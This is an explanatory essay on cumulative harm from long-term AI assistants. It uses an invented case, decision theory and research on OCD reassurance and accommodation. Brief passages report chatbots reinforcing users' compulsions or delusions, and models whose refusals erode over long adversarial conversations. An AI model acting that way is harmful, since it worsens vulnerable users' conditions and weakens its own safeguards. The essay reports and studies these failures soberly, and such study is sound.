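# Cumulative harm from many individually harmless requests to long-term AI assistants

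## What cumulative harm is, and why judging each request misses it

Cumulative harm from an AI assistant is a setback that a person suffers from the pattern of many requests rather than from any one of them. It has become a practical concern because assistants now serve the same people over time and remember them. Alexa+, Amazon's home assistant, keeps to-do lists, updates the family calendar, controls household devices, makes reservations, and carries earlier chats over from one device to the next. Amazon says its shopping assistant also draws on a customer's past purchases and conversations. A system like this can carry out hundreds of small requests for a household over several months, and each may be harmless even as the household slowly becomes worse off.

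### Assistants, memory and trajectories

A long-term assistant is an AI system that serves the same person or household for months and keeps some record of the past. A companion agent is a long-term assistant that people use mainly for conversation, support or company. A household agent acts in the home, for example by ordering goods, keeping calendars and sending messages. The same product can be both a companion agent and a household agent.

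Legislators have so far focused mostly on companion chatbots. California's law (AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025) covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". It exempts stand-alone voice speakers that form no such relationship and are unlikely to provoke an emotional response in the user. New York's law of the same year also refers to a chatbot's ability to retain user history, which California's definition does not, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. A device that only takes orders would probably fall outside California's definition, even if its order log were the best available record of how a household was changing.

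Memory is the information an assistant stores from past sessions and can use in a new one. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) distinguish retrieving stored information from adapting within the current conversation and from changing the model's parameters. An assistant can therefore remember a user for a year without any change to the underlying model.

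A trajectory is the sequence of a user's requests and circumstances over time, including their order, frequency and direction of change. An assistant's memory captures only part of it. Li and colleagues point out that the history of exchanges leaves out how the user understood the replies, what other people advised and what happened elsewhere in the user's life.

### An invented case

In an invented example, a user relies on one assistant for six months. The user's weekly wine order rises from one bottle to four within two months and stays there. The assistant also drafts more and more messages cancelling plans, such as a dinner, a birthday and a weekend away. At night the user asks for reassurance about whether an email sounded rude or a friend is annoyed, twice a week at first and fifteen times a week by the end. The assistant places each order, words each message politely and answers each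 question kindly and truthfully.

There are innocent explanations. A new partner might share the wine and take up evenings once spent with friends. A demanding job could explain both the cancellations and the worry about emails. In a cold winter, people stay in and drink at home instead of in a bar. The wine orders rose once and then stayed level, which fits a second drinker in the house at least as well as a growing habit. The wine orders, the cancellations and the requests for reassurance may also be unrelated.

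### Three conditions

The case is one of cumulative harm only if three conditions hold:

- each request passes a fair check on its own;
- the user ends up worse off in a way that someone can specify;
- the pattern of requests, granted by the assistant, contributes to that result.

A fair check has to include what the assistant can reasonably know about the person at the time. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to health and finance questions from three leading models. They had another model rate the answers' safety on a seven-point scale, once with no information about the user and once with a profile written by professionals in the field. The same answers scored 5 ("safe") without a profile and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with the profiles of highly vulnerable users. Adding up to five facts about the user to the question did not close the gap.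 The team did not validate the rating model against human experts at scale, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

However, advice that ignores a user's debts or illness is bad the first time the assistant gives it, and a well-informed reviewer would catch it. In the invented case, a reviewer could know the user's age, health and income and still approve this week's four bottles. They are concerning when compared with the user's baseline, meaning that user's own earlier level of the behaviour.

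Under the second condition, a change is not harmful in itself. Four bottles of wine a week would not be a setback on that basis alone, but lost sleep, a lost friendship or a dependence the user does not want would be. The third condition requires the pattern to contribute to the harm, though it need not be the only cause. If the user would have bought the same wine at the corner shop and cancelled the same dinners without the assistant, the assistant has recorded a decline but not contributed to it. Theories of repeated choice explain how acceptable steps can add up to a bad result.

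### Problems that look similar

When a single request is dangerous, the danger is visible in its wording. For example, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, describes a user who asks how to whittle a knife in order to kill their sister. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a request looks ordinary alone but alarming beside signs of distress in an earlier chat. OpenAI's remedy includes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, the update improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

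That work covers only acute danger, and it depends on finding a request whose meaning changes when read with the user's history. The hypothetical user never makes such a request, because an order for wine means the same thing even when read with the full six months of history.

A second related problem is the harmful task that someone splits into innocent-looking parts, usually to hurt other people. That person has a plan to uncover, and the parts fit together into something usable. The wine buyer has no plan and is the one at risk. Anthropic suggests that Claude think of its answers as policies by imagining a thousand different users who send the same message. This does not help much with the wine buyer, since most people who order four bottles of wine are presumably fine, and the exercise would favour approval every week. Because it compares different users, it would miss a pattern in one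 user's orders over several months.

Safeguards can also weaken within one long chat. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models that at first refused harmful requests became much more likely to comply as an adversarial user persisted. The later answers in such a chat would fail if checked individually, unlike the answers in cumulative harm, which all pass.

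Repetition can also do good. A language student asks for the same drills every evening, and a patient wants a daily prompt to do the exercises a physiotherapist prescribed. Fifteen requests a week for vocabulary practice count the same as fifteen for reassurance. Anthropic accepts reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection", and gives the example of someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. The company also lists "enabling unhealthy patterns" among the things people consider corrosive in a relationship.

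### The trajectory neglect argument

Li and colleagues argue that AI safety work is prone to "trajectory neglect", meaning that it underestimates harms that depend on a history of use because it prioritizes vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They consider institutions and society as well as the welfare of individual users, but their reasons apply closely to the invented case.

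Such harm is hard to notice because a slow shift in a user's confidence or reliance leaves no record as clear as the text of a dangerous answer. A clear record also makes a failure easier for a company to reproduce and assign to a team. A reviewer who samples one of the nightly exchanges sees a kind reply to a worried person. The user may not notice the change either. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that long interaction can reshape emotional responses until a person no longer notices what they have stopped caring about. The argument is philosophical, and the paper does not measure how often this happens.

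Cumulative harm is also hard to attribute. When someone grows isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the isolation may be driving the use, or both. The cancelled dinners are consistent with all three explanations. Telling them apart requires repeated observation and a suitable comparison, and one household's log contains no comparison.

Cumulative harm is also hard to measure. A test of outputs has a target behaviour and a scoring rule, but researchers studying trajectories have to choose an outcome, a duration, a baseline and a size of change that matters, and reasonable people will choose differently. An average can hide a group that fares badly, yet searching many subgroups can produce false positives.

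Li and colleagues therefore conclude only that finding nothing unacceptable in a sample of a system's outputs does not show that the system is safe for sustained use. This is true even when the samples span several turns, if evaluators label only the final answer.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same thirty messages, one a day, to fifteen models. The messages were written in the voice of an isolated, sleepless man who drifts from odd experiences into psychotic ideas. Four raters judged every reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 described the situation in clinical terms on day 3. Six models did so only from day 21 onward, and four never did. Two versions of GPT-5.1 came to recognise the problem but never advised the man to step away from the chatbot. The team ran the test in November and December 2025 on models of several generations, and the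 script ends far more alarmingly than the wine order in the invented case, so the results are weak evidence of how a current assistant would handle that case. The method still applies, because sending messages in sequence can show the day on which a model first recognises a decline, which no test of isolated messages can measure.

Li and colleagues state most of the limits of the trajectory neglect argument. Their position paper relies on a comparison with social media, and its central feedback loop, in which flattery invites disclosure and disclosure enables manipulation, is a hypothesis. The gap in the evidence could hide a great deal of harm or very little. They warn repeatedly that repetition alone is not evidence of harm, since advice is meant to change people and a good assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. An assessment has to identify an adverse outcome and then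 examine how it relates to AI use. Without that requirement, the argument would make every tool that people use daily suspect. They respond to the objection that long studies are costly and delay useful products by arguing that the evidence should match the role, so a persistent personal adviser needs more of it than a tool for one isolated task.

### Effects that appear only over time

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google researchers, lists adverse outcomes that an assessment should look for. It defines longitudinal effects as impacts that become more pronounced, or only surface, as an interaction goes on, and sorts ten of them into four groups.

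| Group | Effect | Why it takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective | Parasocial attachment: a human-like bond with the AI | The bond strengthens as the system remembers past interactions |
| Socio-affective | Emotional dependence that displaces human relationships | It surfaces only under sustained use, as social habits shift |
| Cognitive | Offloading of reasoning and memory, with loss of skill | Skills fade through lack of practice, which no single session shows |
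| Cognitive | Over-reliance and misjudged trust | Trust drifts away from actual performance as use becomes habit |
| Epistemic | Reinforcement of delusions | Accumulated context raises the risk; brief exchanges on the same content go safely |
| Epistemic | Convergence of political or moral views | Very small shifts compound over many sessions |
| Epistemic | Persuasion or manipulation in small doses | Pressure spread across sessions escapes detectors that examine one session |
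| Epistemic | Drift in values and goals | It shows only over a span in which people themselves develop |
| Clinical | New or worsening mental-health problems | Onset and escalation are legible only across a trajectory |
| Clinical | Compulsive use | The rate and degree of use escalate |

Elapsed time can matter more than the amount of text. Mitchell and colleagues describe a user who signals depressive thoughts ten times. Within one conversation, the signals may reflect curiosity about the topic, but across ten weekly sessions they may point to a more serious pattern. The two records are about equally long, so a system that judges time by the volume of text cannot tell them apart. Studies from 2023 to 2025 found that language models often misjudged elapsed time even when they had exact times to work from. Similarly, fifteen requests for reassurance from the invented user on one bad night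 mean something different from fifteen every week.

The taxonomy does not rank its entries by likelihood, and the support for them is uneven. Its sources go back to a 1956 article on audiences and mass media for attachment, and to a 2008 study of satellite navigation for loss of skill. Studies that followed chatbot users for weeks or months are more directly relevant. The taxonomy is also about chatbots, so it only partly covers household agents. The nightly reassurance could fall under emotional dependence, and so could the cancelled plans if the assistant is taking the friends' place. The wine has no obvious entry, because "compulsive use" in the table refers to the chatbot itself, not to goods that an assistant orders on request.

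## Why a series of acceptable choices can leave a person worse off

A person can choose sensibly at every step and still reach a result they would reject. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers how a rational person should respond to this. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have proposed several explanations, and three of them fit requests to a long-term assistant: the steps may be too small to notice, the person may give too much weight to the present, or each choice may lower the value of later ones. The explanations differ in what would change the person's mind and in whether turning down one request would help.

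### Steps too small to notice

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who wears a device that passes electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the man cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may stay where he is or be paid $10,000 to advance one step, but he may never go back. A free trial period every week lets him compare settings, so he knows what the high ones feel like. Each week he has a clear reason to advance, because he gains money and feels no worse. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million and would gladly give it all up to return to 0.

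Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes a passage in which Quinn says most people are in a similar position with food, cigarettes and idle hours. The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1000, yet he prefers 0 to 1000. Standard rational choice theory rules out such circular preferences. If each setting n has a value V(n) that combines the money and the pain, the changes in value from all the steps add up to V(1000) − V(0). That total is negative, so at least one step must have made him worse off.

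Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn's reasoning is mistaken. In their argument, as Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) present it in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, the wearer has a longer trial period, tries the settings in varying order, and describes each one as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. Someone then counts how often each setting gets each description. Because the lowest and highest settings clearly differ, the counts must differ between at least some neighbouring settings. One setting might be called "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4%. The wearer should treat that as evidence of a real difference in pain, and at some point the extra pain will outweigh the extra money.

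Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the wearer may care only about how the current feels now, not about how often he would use a word on other occasions. They also offer a case with no hidden difference to find. Suppose each cigarette carries a small, independent chance of causing cancer. At an invented risk of 1 in 10,000 per cigarette, a smoker has about a 37% chance of avoiding cancer after 10,000 cigarettes and less than a 1% chance after 50,000. Each cigarette trades a little pleasure against the same tiny risk, so there is no particular cigarette at which the trade stops being worthwhile. Standard theory seems to allow a smoker with stable preferences only two policies, always smoking or never smoking, yet smoking a few and then stopping looks reasonable.

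One answer is that people have vague projects, which no single act completes or ruins. Someone writing a book must write often enough, but could always have read one more newspaper article and still finished. Such a project requires something of the person over the whole period, but at each moment it only gives a permission. The self-torturer has two vague projects, a life fairly free of pain and a reasonable amount of money. He must stop somewhere that satisfies both, but he may stop at any point in that range. A pattern of acts can therefore be irrational even though no single act in it is.

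Critics doubt that vagueness explains the problem. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that such aims are matters of degree, so less pain is better by degrees and there is no vague threshold to reach. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, objects that most vague projects just restate the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. This dispute has limited importance for an assistant because both sides agree that the self-torturer has reason to stop well before the end. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, an assistant that raises the pattern at the fortieth order need not explain why it didn't do so at the thirty-ninth.

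In their variant with an amnesiac self-torturer, he forgets every earlier step, blames the pain on an accidental injury and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems reasonable each time he accepts, even though he ends up in the same agony. An assistant that keeps no record of a user's requests is in much the same position. With a record, it can compare this month with the user's baseline, which is far enough back for the difference to show. Comparing this week with last week is less useful because the two will look alike.

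Refusing once would do little for the self-torturer. At setting 400, he would give up $10,000 to avoid a difference he cannot feel, and if he accepted the following week, he would only have delayed the next step. Only a decision that covers all the remaining steps would protect him. Most users of an assistant are better placed because they can usually cut back later, though they cannot always recover the sleep or friendship they lost in the meantime.

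The philosopher Derek Parfit's case of the harmless torturers, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concerns the responsibility of whoever supplies the steps. As the New Statesman retells it, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that raises every victim's pain by an imperceptible amount, and together they cause agony. Parfit held that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses this view. Each torturer can point to 999 others, but one assistant may fulfil every request in a series, so its developer has a weaker excuse for judging each contribution separately. The comparison is limited because Parfit's victims neither ask for the button presses nor gain anything from them.

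### Present bias

Present bias, unlike the self-torturer's difficulty, depends on impatience. A person with present bias gives extra weight to what happens now over everything that happens later. Such people change their minds as time passes, because their preference for the earlier of two moments grows as that moment approaches. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) showed how much this can harm even someone who knows all the drawbacks of a choice.

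Suppose a request brings an immediate benefit v and a later harm c, and the person multiplies everything in the future by a weight β between 0 and 1. At the moment of choice, the request seems worth v − βc. When the person considers it in advance, the benefit and the harm are both in the future, so it seems worth β(v − c). This second formula appears in *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), a set of Duke University lecture slides.

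A user might ask a household agent to order a late-night takeaway. The meal has a benefit of 3 now and a harm of 5 later, through poor sleep and lost money, and the user gives later effects half weight. At eleven at night the order seems worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the user places it. That morning, when both effects were still in the future, it would have seemed worth 0.5 × (3 − 5) = −1. Without discounting, each order leaves the user worse off by 2, and a hundred orders by 200, even though each one seemed like a small gain at the time. With the same later harm and half weight, the user will order any meal whose immediate benefit is between 2.5 and 5 and end up worse off. If the user gave later effects nine-tenths weight, this would happen only for benefits between 4.5 and 5.

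O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish naive people, who wrongly expect to be free of the bias in future, from sophisticated people, who foresee it. A naive user believes that tonight's takeaway is the last. They found that whether foreseeing the bias helps depends on the activity. Sophisticated people are less likely to put off a task whose unpleasant part comes first, such as a tax return, but when the reward comes first, they may take it even earlier than naive people do.

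In an invented example, a voucher is worth 4 today, 7 tomorrow or 12 the day after, and its holder counts any later value at half. A naive holder expects to wait for the 12, which counts as 6 today, and so turns down the 4. Tomorrow the 12 still counts as only 6, so the holder takes the 7. A sophisticated holder foresees giving in tomorrow, compares 4 with half of 7, and cashes the voucher today, getting 4 instead of 7. O'Donoghue and Rabin's model covers an activity that a person does exactly once, so it does not carry over neatly to repeated choices such as ordering a hundred takeaways. It does give a reason to be careful about telling users that they will probably give in again, since some may conclude that there is no point in holding out tonight.

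Information about later harm often won't change a present-biased choice. The user in the example already knows that the takeaway's harm is 5, and at eleven at night would decline only if they believed it was more than 6. Asking earlier works better. If the agent asks in the morning whether to accept late orders that night, the user will decline without learning anything new about food or sleep. A record of past orders can also help a naive user, because it contradicts their belief that this order will be the last.

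A single refusal does more good here than in the self-torturer's case because it saves 2 units. However, the user faces the same choice the next night, and a user who thinks the meal is worth having can order it through another app. A limit the user sets in the morning covers the whole series and matches what the user wanted at that time. Whether the morning or the late-night preference should count is a separate question.

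### Melioration

People may also choose badly through melioration, which means picking whichever option is better at the moment and ignoring how that choice affects later returns. *Melioration* (Herrnstein and Prelec, 1991) argues that this happens with choices spread over time, such as how often to exercise, how much freelance work to accept or how to divide leisure. It notes that people's complaints about their own choices tend to concern such matters.

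Let x be the share of evenings a user spends with a companion agent. An evening with the agent is worth 8 − 5x, and an evening with friends is worth 6 − 5x. Both values fall as x rises, perhaps because neglected friends stop calling and the user has less to talk about with anyone, including the agent. The average evening is worth x(8 − 5x) + (1 − x)(6 − 5x), or 6 − 3x.

| Share of evenings with the agent | Evening with the agent | Evening with friends | Average evening |
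|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The agent is better by 2 every night, yet someone who always chooses it ends up with evenings worth half as much as at the start. That person can also truthfully say the agent is better company than friends, because the value of an evening with friends has fallen to 1.

The loss is hard to detect because it is spread over many evenings. If the values depend on the last 30 evenings, moving one evening from friends to the agent gains 2 that night but lowers the value of each of the next 30 evenings by about 0.17, for a total loss of 5. If the values depended on the last 300 evenings, the total loss would still be 5, but each evening's value would fall by less than 0.02.

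Laboratory experiments have used the same payoff structure. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier test in which 17 people had ten minutes to earn as many two-cent payments as they could by pressing either of two keys. One key's wait was always two seconds shorter than the other's, but choosing that key lengthened the waits for both over the next ten choices. Nobody found the best strategy, which was to avoid the quicker key. All but one person pressed it more often than the slower one, and pressing it every time earned only 67% of the possible total.

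The 1993 experiments also tested whether information helps, using a similar pair of options. One group of twelve people received no hint, a second was told that repeated choices might change the speed of payment, and a third was told which option slowed payment from both options and which sped it up. By the last third of the session, the groups were choosing the harmful option 86%, 73% and 40% of the time, respectively. The second group's figure had been 58% earlier in the session, so the ‌general hint had become less effective. Even with the explicit hint, only three of the twelve came close to the best result. Some people could state the right rule afterwards but had not followed it, and others had distrusted the instructions because their own experience seemed to contradict them.

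In another experiment, half of the 64 participants saw an arrow that tracked the share of their recent choices going to one option, with no explanation of what it meant. The arrow had no significant effect overall. A companion agent that only reports "22 evenings this month" may have equally little effect. The user also needs to know how those evenings could be affecting their other evenings, and the agent may not have that information. The numbers in the table are invented, and practising difficult conversations with an agent might make a user enjoy evenings with friends more. The experiments also differ greatly from friendship, since they lasted about an hour and paid small sums.

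Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, also found that most participants meliorated, but they question whether this is a failure of reasoning. They calculated that an unbiased learner who was uncertain how the environment worked would choose the same way. If they are right, the participants mainly lacked information. That is consistent with the large effect of the explicit hint, but not with the nine people who had the hint and still fell short.

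If the agent declined to talk for one evening and the user saw friends, the user would lose 2 that night and gain 5 over the following month. The user would notice the loss but barely notice the gain, and the next day talking to the agent would again look better by 2. If the user spent the evening alone instead, there might be no later gain either. To raise the average from 3 to 4.5, the user would have to change their habits and switch half of all evenings back to seeing friends.

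### Rational addiction

A person may have knowingly accepted a pattern that looks like one of these traps. *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) argues that even strong addictions usually follow from a consistent plan to get the most out of life over time. The paper applies this idea to addictions to alcohol, cigarettes, work, television and other people.

In their model, past consumption builds up a stock that affects how much a person enjoys the good now. With a harmful good, a larger stock makes the same amount less satisfying (tolerance), and consuming more now leads to consuming more later (reinforcement). A rational consumer counts these effects in the full price, which is the market price plus the money value of the future harm. In the invented case of the rising wine orders, such a user would have weighed the later harm, decided that the wine was worth it, and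 made the same choice if deciding in advance.

Becker and Murphy use a deliberately weak idea of rationality. It allows a person to discount the future so heavily that later harm hardly counts, so a choice can be rational in their sense and still leave the person badly off. The evidence for their model is mixed. *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, found earlier support for it "very fragile". The paper tested the model using cigarette taxes that US states had enacted but not yet put into effect, and found strong evidence that consumption fell when a future increase was announced. Smokers therefore look ahead to some extent. But a present-biased smoker who gives future consequences half their weight would also look ahead, so this finding alone does not show that the smokers were following a consistent plan.

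If the user is following such a plan, reminding them of downsides they have already considered will change nothing. New facts might, such as a medical result that raises the expected harm. A refusal would act like a price rise that lasts one day, and Becker and Murphy calculate that temporary price changes affect consumption less than permanent ones do. When a habit has settled at a stable level, the effect of the interruption fades. But some habits have a tipping point, below which consumption gradually falls to zero and above which it keeps growing. Near that point, even a small interruption could have lasting effects, as could a temporary shock such as divorce or unemployment. An assistant would rarely know that a user was that close.

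A consistent plan and present bias can produce the same purchases, so an assistant cannot tell them apart from order logs. It might be able to by asking the user at different times. Someone with present bias may say on Monday that they don't want the wine they will order on Friday, while someone with a consistent plan will give the same answer on both days unless circumstances change. If the user still wants the wine when asked on Monday, that is some evidence that they accept the harm, although a user who has underestimated the harm would also say yes.

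## How everyday help can keep a problem going

Helping someone with a need can make that need stronger. Psychologists explain this through negative reinforcement, in which people repeat whatever makes an unpleasant feeling stop. Someone who feels better after asking a question, skipping a party or having a drink is more likely to do it again the next time they feel bad. If doing it also keeps them from learning that they could have coped without it, the bad feeling comes back as strong as before. Relatives and friends have always provided this kind of relief, and clinicians have studied its effects.

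### Reassurance and accommodation

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have obsessions, which are unwanted, distressing thoughts, urges or images, and compulsions, which are acts that reduce the distress. A common compulsion is asking someone to confirm that nothing is wrong. The invented user who asks at night whether an email sounded rude may not have OCD, but the exchange can work in the same way. The assistant replies that the email was fine, the worry stops within seconds, and the user goes to sleep.

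*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) explains what such a user may fail to learn. It draws on exposure and response prevention, the psychological treatment for OCD with the most evidence behind it, in which patients face what they fear without performing the compulsion. According to the theory the paper uses, the old fear survives treatment, but a new memory of safety forms and inhibits it. That memory forms when patients expect something bad to happen, tolerate the uncertainty, and then see that it doesn't.

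Suppose the user sends the email on Tuesday and gets a friendly answer on Thursday. If they spent two days fearing the worst, the answer shows them that their fear was wrong. But if the assistant reassured them on Tuesday night, they were no longer expecting a bad answer, so the friendly one doesn't teach them this. They have the same worry about the next email, and they remember that asking the assistant stopped it last time.

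Clinicians use the term accommodation for help from others that relieves distress now but keeps the underlying problem going. Parents of children with OCD may answer the same question many times, supply objects for rituals, do the checking or cleaning themselves, or rearrange the family's routines. *Clinical significance of family accommodation and parental psychological distress* notes that parents do this with good intentions and that more than 90% report at least some accommodation.

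More accommodation usually goes with worse symptoms. A systematic review, *Social Support and Symptom Severity Among Patients With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, covered 17 studies of this link, and 16 found it. In one of them, relatives' participation in rituals correlated at just over 0.5 with the severity of both obsessions and compulsions, while some correlations with particular symptoms were nearer 0.2. But severe symptoms also put relatives under more pressure to give in, so either could be causing the other. *Closing the Gap for Children with OCD* reports that children whose families accommodate more before treatment do less well in it. This could be because accommodation is harmful, or because severe cases are harder to treat.

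Lebowitz and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when parents change their behaviour. They randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to one of two treatments (HCPLive). In the SPACE programme (Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions), only the parents saw a therapist. They learned to acknowledge the child's fear, express confidence that the child could cope with it, and gradually reduce their accommodation. In the other group, the children had cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a standard talking treatment, and their parents only received information about it (Hicklin, *Supportive parenting can reduce child's anxiety*). Both treatments took 12 weekly sessions. The clinician who assessed the children did not know which treatment each had received (Physician's Weekly).

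About 60% of the children in each group no longer had any anxiety disorder after treatment, according to Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior*. Symptoms improved significantly in 87.5% of the SPACE group and 75.5% of the CBT group. The researchers designed the trial to show that SPACE was no worse than CBT, so the gap between those two figures doesn't establish that SPACE works better. Only 97 of the 124 children completed every session and assessment.

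The trial shows that an anxious child can improve about as much when only the parents get treatment as when the child does. Less accommodation may not have been the reason, because the parents also learned to be more supportive. The trial also had no untreated group, so it is unclear how many children would have improved anyway. An assistant that only stopped answering would copy part of the programme, leaving out the support.

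Clinicians have begun to describe the same cycle with chatbots. Friars and Flynn (2025) raised it in a letter from a psychiatric service in Dublin, *Generative AI Large Language Models and Reassurance-Seeking in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder*. A group of clinicians convened by the Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA) agreed that reassurance from a chatbot can calm someone with OCD in the moment but often strengthens the cycle over time.

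Users also describe this loop. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD and found that 31 described compulsions involving AI: seeking reassurance, confessing, or having the chatbot make decisions. One person said that without ChatGPT they would be asking their parents all the time. Another had stopped asking friends these questions and suspected the friends saw this as improvement. Moving the questions to a chatbot can therefore hide the problem from the people most likely to notice it. But one poster said AI always got them out of a spiral, and another reported that ChatGPT had eventually refused to keep reassuring them. Barkhuff coded the posts alone and did not draw them at random, so they show that the loop exists but not how common it is.

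A chatbot differs from a parent mainly in having no natural limit, whereas relatives hesitate, get tired and eventually object. Zaboski and colleagues suggest five things that determine how much room an answer leaves for learning: how fast it comes, how completely it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, how much effort it takes to get, and how often the person can get it. An assistant can leave little room for learning on all five counts, at any hour. A person who answered instantly, with certainty and without limit would do the same damage, and a model that hedged more would do less. They also state that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens this kind of learning, so the case rests on its similarity to human accommodation.

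One large audit seems to point the other way. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play users in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Each user had one of five psychological vulnerabilities and one of six aims. Another model rated the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (least concerning) to 10 (most concerning). The ratings were lowest for users with OCD and for users who wanted reassurance. Newer models generally did better than older ones, except those from xAI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02.

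However, those conversations lasted at most ten exchanges, and the team tested the models without the stored memory that a consumer product may have. The invented user's conversations are short, kind and spread over six months. The audit's results are reassuring about any one of those evenings but provide little evidence about their combined effect.

The same question can also lead to useful help. Someone writing their first formal email in a second language asks whether a phrase sounds rude. The assistant says it does and suggests a softer one, the person sends the email, and next time they know which phrase to use. An important sign of the difference, according to Zaboski and colleagues, is when the person stops asking. This person stops when the task is finished, whereas someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right. The researchers would also ask whether the person still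 gets to test the feared outcome, whether they can use the skill without the chatbot, and, for a patient, whether using the chatbot fits the treatment plan. Nobody has yet shown that these signs reliably distinguish the two cases.

### Avoidance

An assistant can help a user avoid something they fear. For example, a user who dreads Friday's dinner asks for a message cancelling it and feels relieved as soon as it is sent. But they don't find out whether the dinner would have been bearable, so they expect the next one to go just as badly, and now they have an absence to explain. After several refusals, friends may stop inviting them.

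Writing an excuse used to be unpleasant, which gave people a small reason to go instead of cancelling. An assistant that drafts a warm, plausible excuse in seconds removes that reason. A household agent can go further and do the feared task itself. If it phones the dentist or reads the bank's letters for someone who is afraid to, the appointment gets made and the bills get paid, which are real benefits. But the person gets no evidence that they could have done it themselves, and will want the agent to do it again next month.

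Anxious people have reasons to prefer this arrangement. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* points out that a chatbot is available on demand, does not directly judge the user, and lets the user set the pace. It also warns against equating frequent use with dependence. A link between anxiety and chatbot use does not show that the chatbot caused the anxiety. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

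Clinicians also disagree about how much help with a feared situation is too much. A safety behaviour is something a person does to feel protected, such as carrying a phone everywhere or only going to parties with a friend. The traditional objection is that the person then believes the phone or the friend kept them safe, so the fear persists. Rachman, Radomsky and Shafran (2008), in *Safety Behaviour: A Reconsideration*, argued that this objection is too sweeping and that judicious use of safety behaviours, especially early on, can make treatment bearable enough for people to start and continue.

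Rachman and colleagues tested the idea in 2011 with volunteers who repeatedly touched something they found contaminating. One group had to go without cleaning, while the other used a hygienic wipe after every touch. Feelings of contamination fell substantially in both groups, even though wiping should have interfered with the learning according to the traditional view. The improvement was still there two weeks later.

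The people with wipes did touch the object, though. The wipe made it easier to approach what they feared, whereas a user who cancels dinner avoids it. Writing an opening line for the user to say at the table, or helping them plan to stay for an hour and then leave, is more like offering the wipe. Rachman's argument supports that kind of help, but it gives little support to an assistant writing a user's excuses for a year.

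Email drafting shows how hard it can be to tell helpful use from compulsion. Barkhuff counts among the compulsions the case of a poster who gets anxious about writing to a supervisor and has ChatGPT phrase the emails. Zaboski and colleagues list efficient email drafting among the helpful uses that treatment should protect, and say that a patient who finishes treatment unable to draft an email "has only traded one impairment for another". Both could be right about different people. The help brings the user closer to what they fear if it means the supervisor hears about problems sooner, but it has become a safety behaviour that isn't fading if the user can no longer send two lines without it.

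Declining dinner can be brave for someone who says yes to everything because they are terrified of disappointing people. If an assistant helps them decline Friday's dinner and the friend replies that it's no problem, they learn that saying no did not end the friendship. The wording may be identical to that of the anxious user's excuse, so an assistant can't tell from the text of the request which person it is helping.

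### Easier consumption

With alcohol, gambling, food and shopping, an agent can contribute to harm just by saving the user effort. The user asks for wine, a takeaway, more money in a betting account or the jacket they saw earlier, and a craving or bad mood lifts, at least for the evening. If this had taken longer, the urge might have faded without being satisfied, and the user could have learned that urges do fade. The next request is more likely because this one brought relief, and because the agent now has the address, card and usual order on file.

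Effort deters a present-biased person particularly well because they feel it immediately. The late-night takeaway in the earlier example seemed worth 0.5 at the moment of ordering. If getting the meal also takes 1 unit of effort, because the user has to get dressed and go out, it seems worth −0.5 and the user goes to bed. One unit of effort tonight deters this user as much as two units of harm tomorrow, because they give tomorrow's harm half weight. If an agent cuts the effort to 0.1, the meal seems worth 0.4, so the user orders it and ends up 2.1 worse off, counting the effort.

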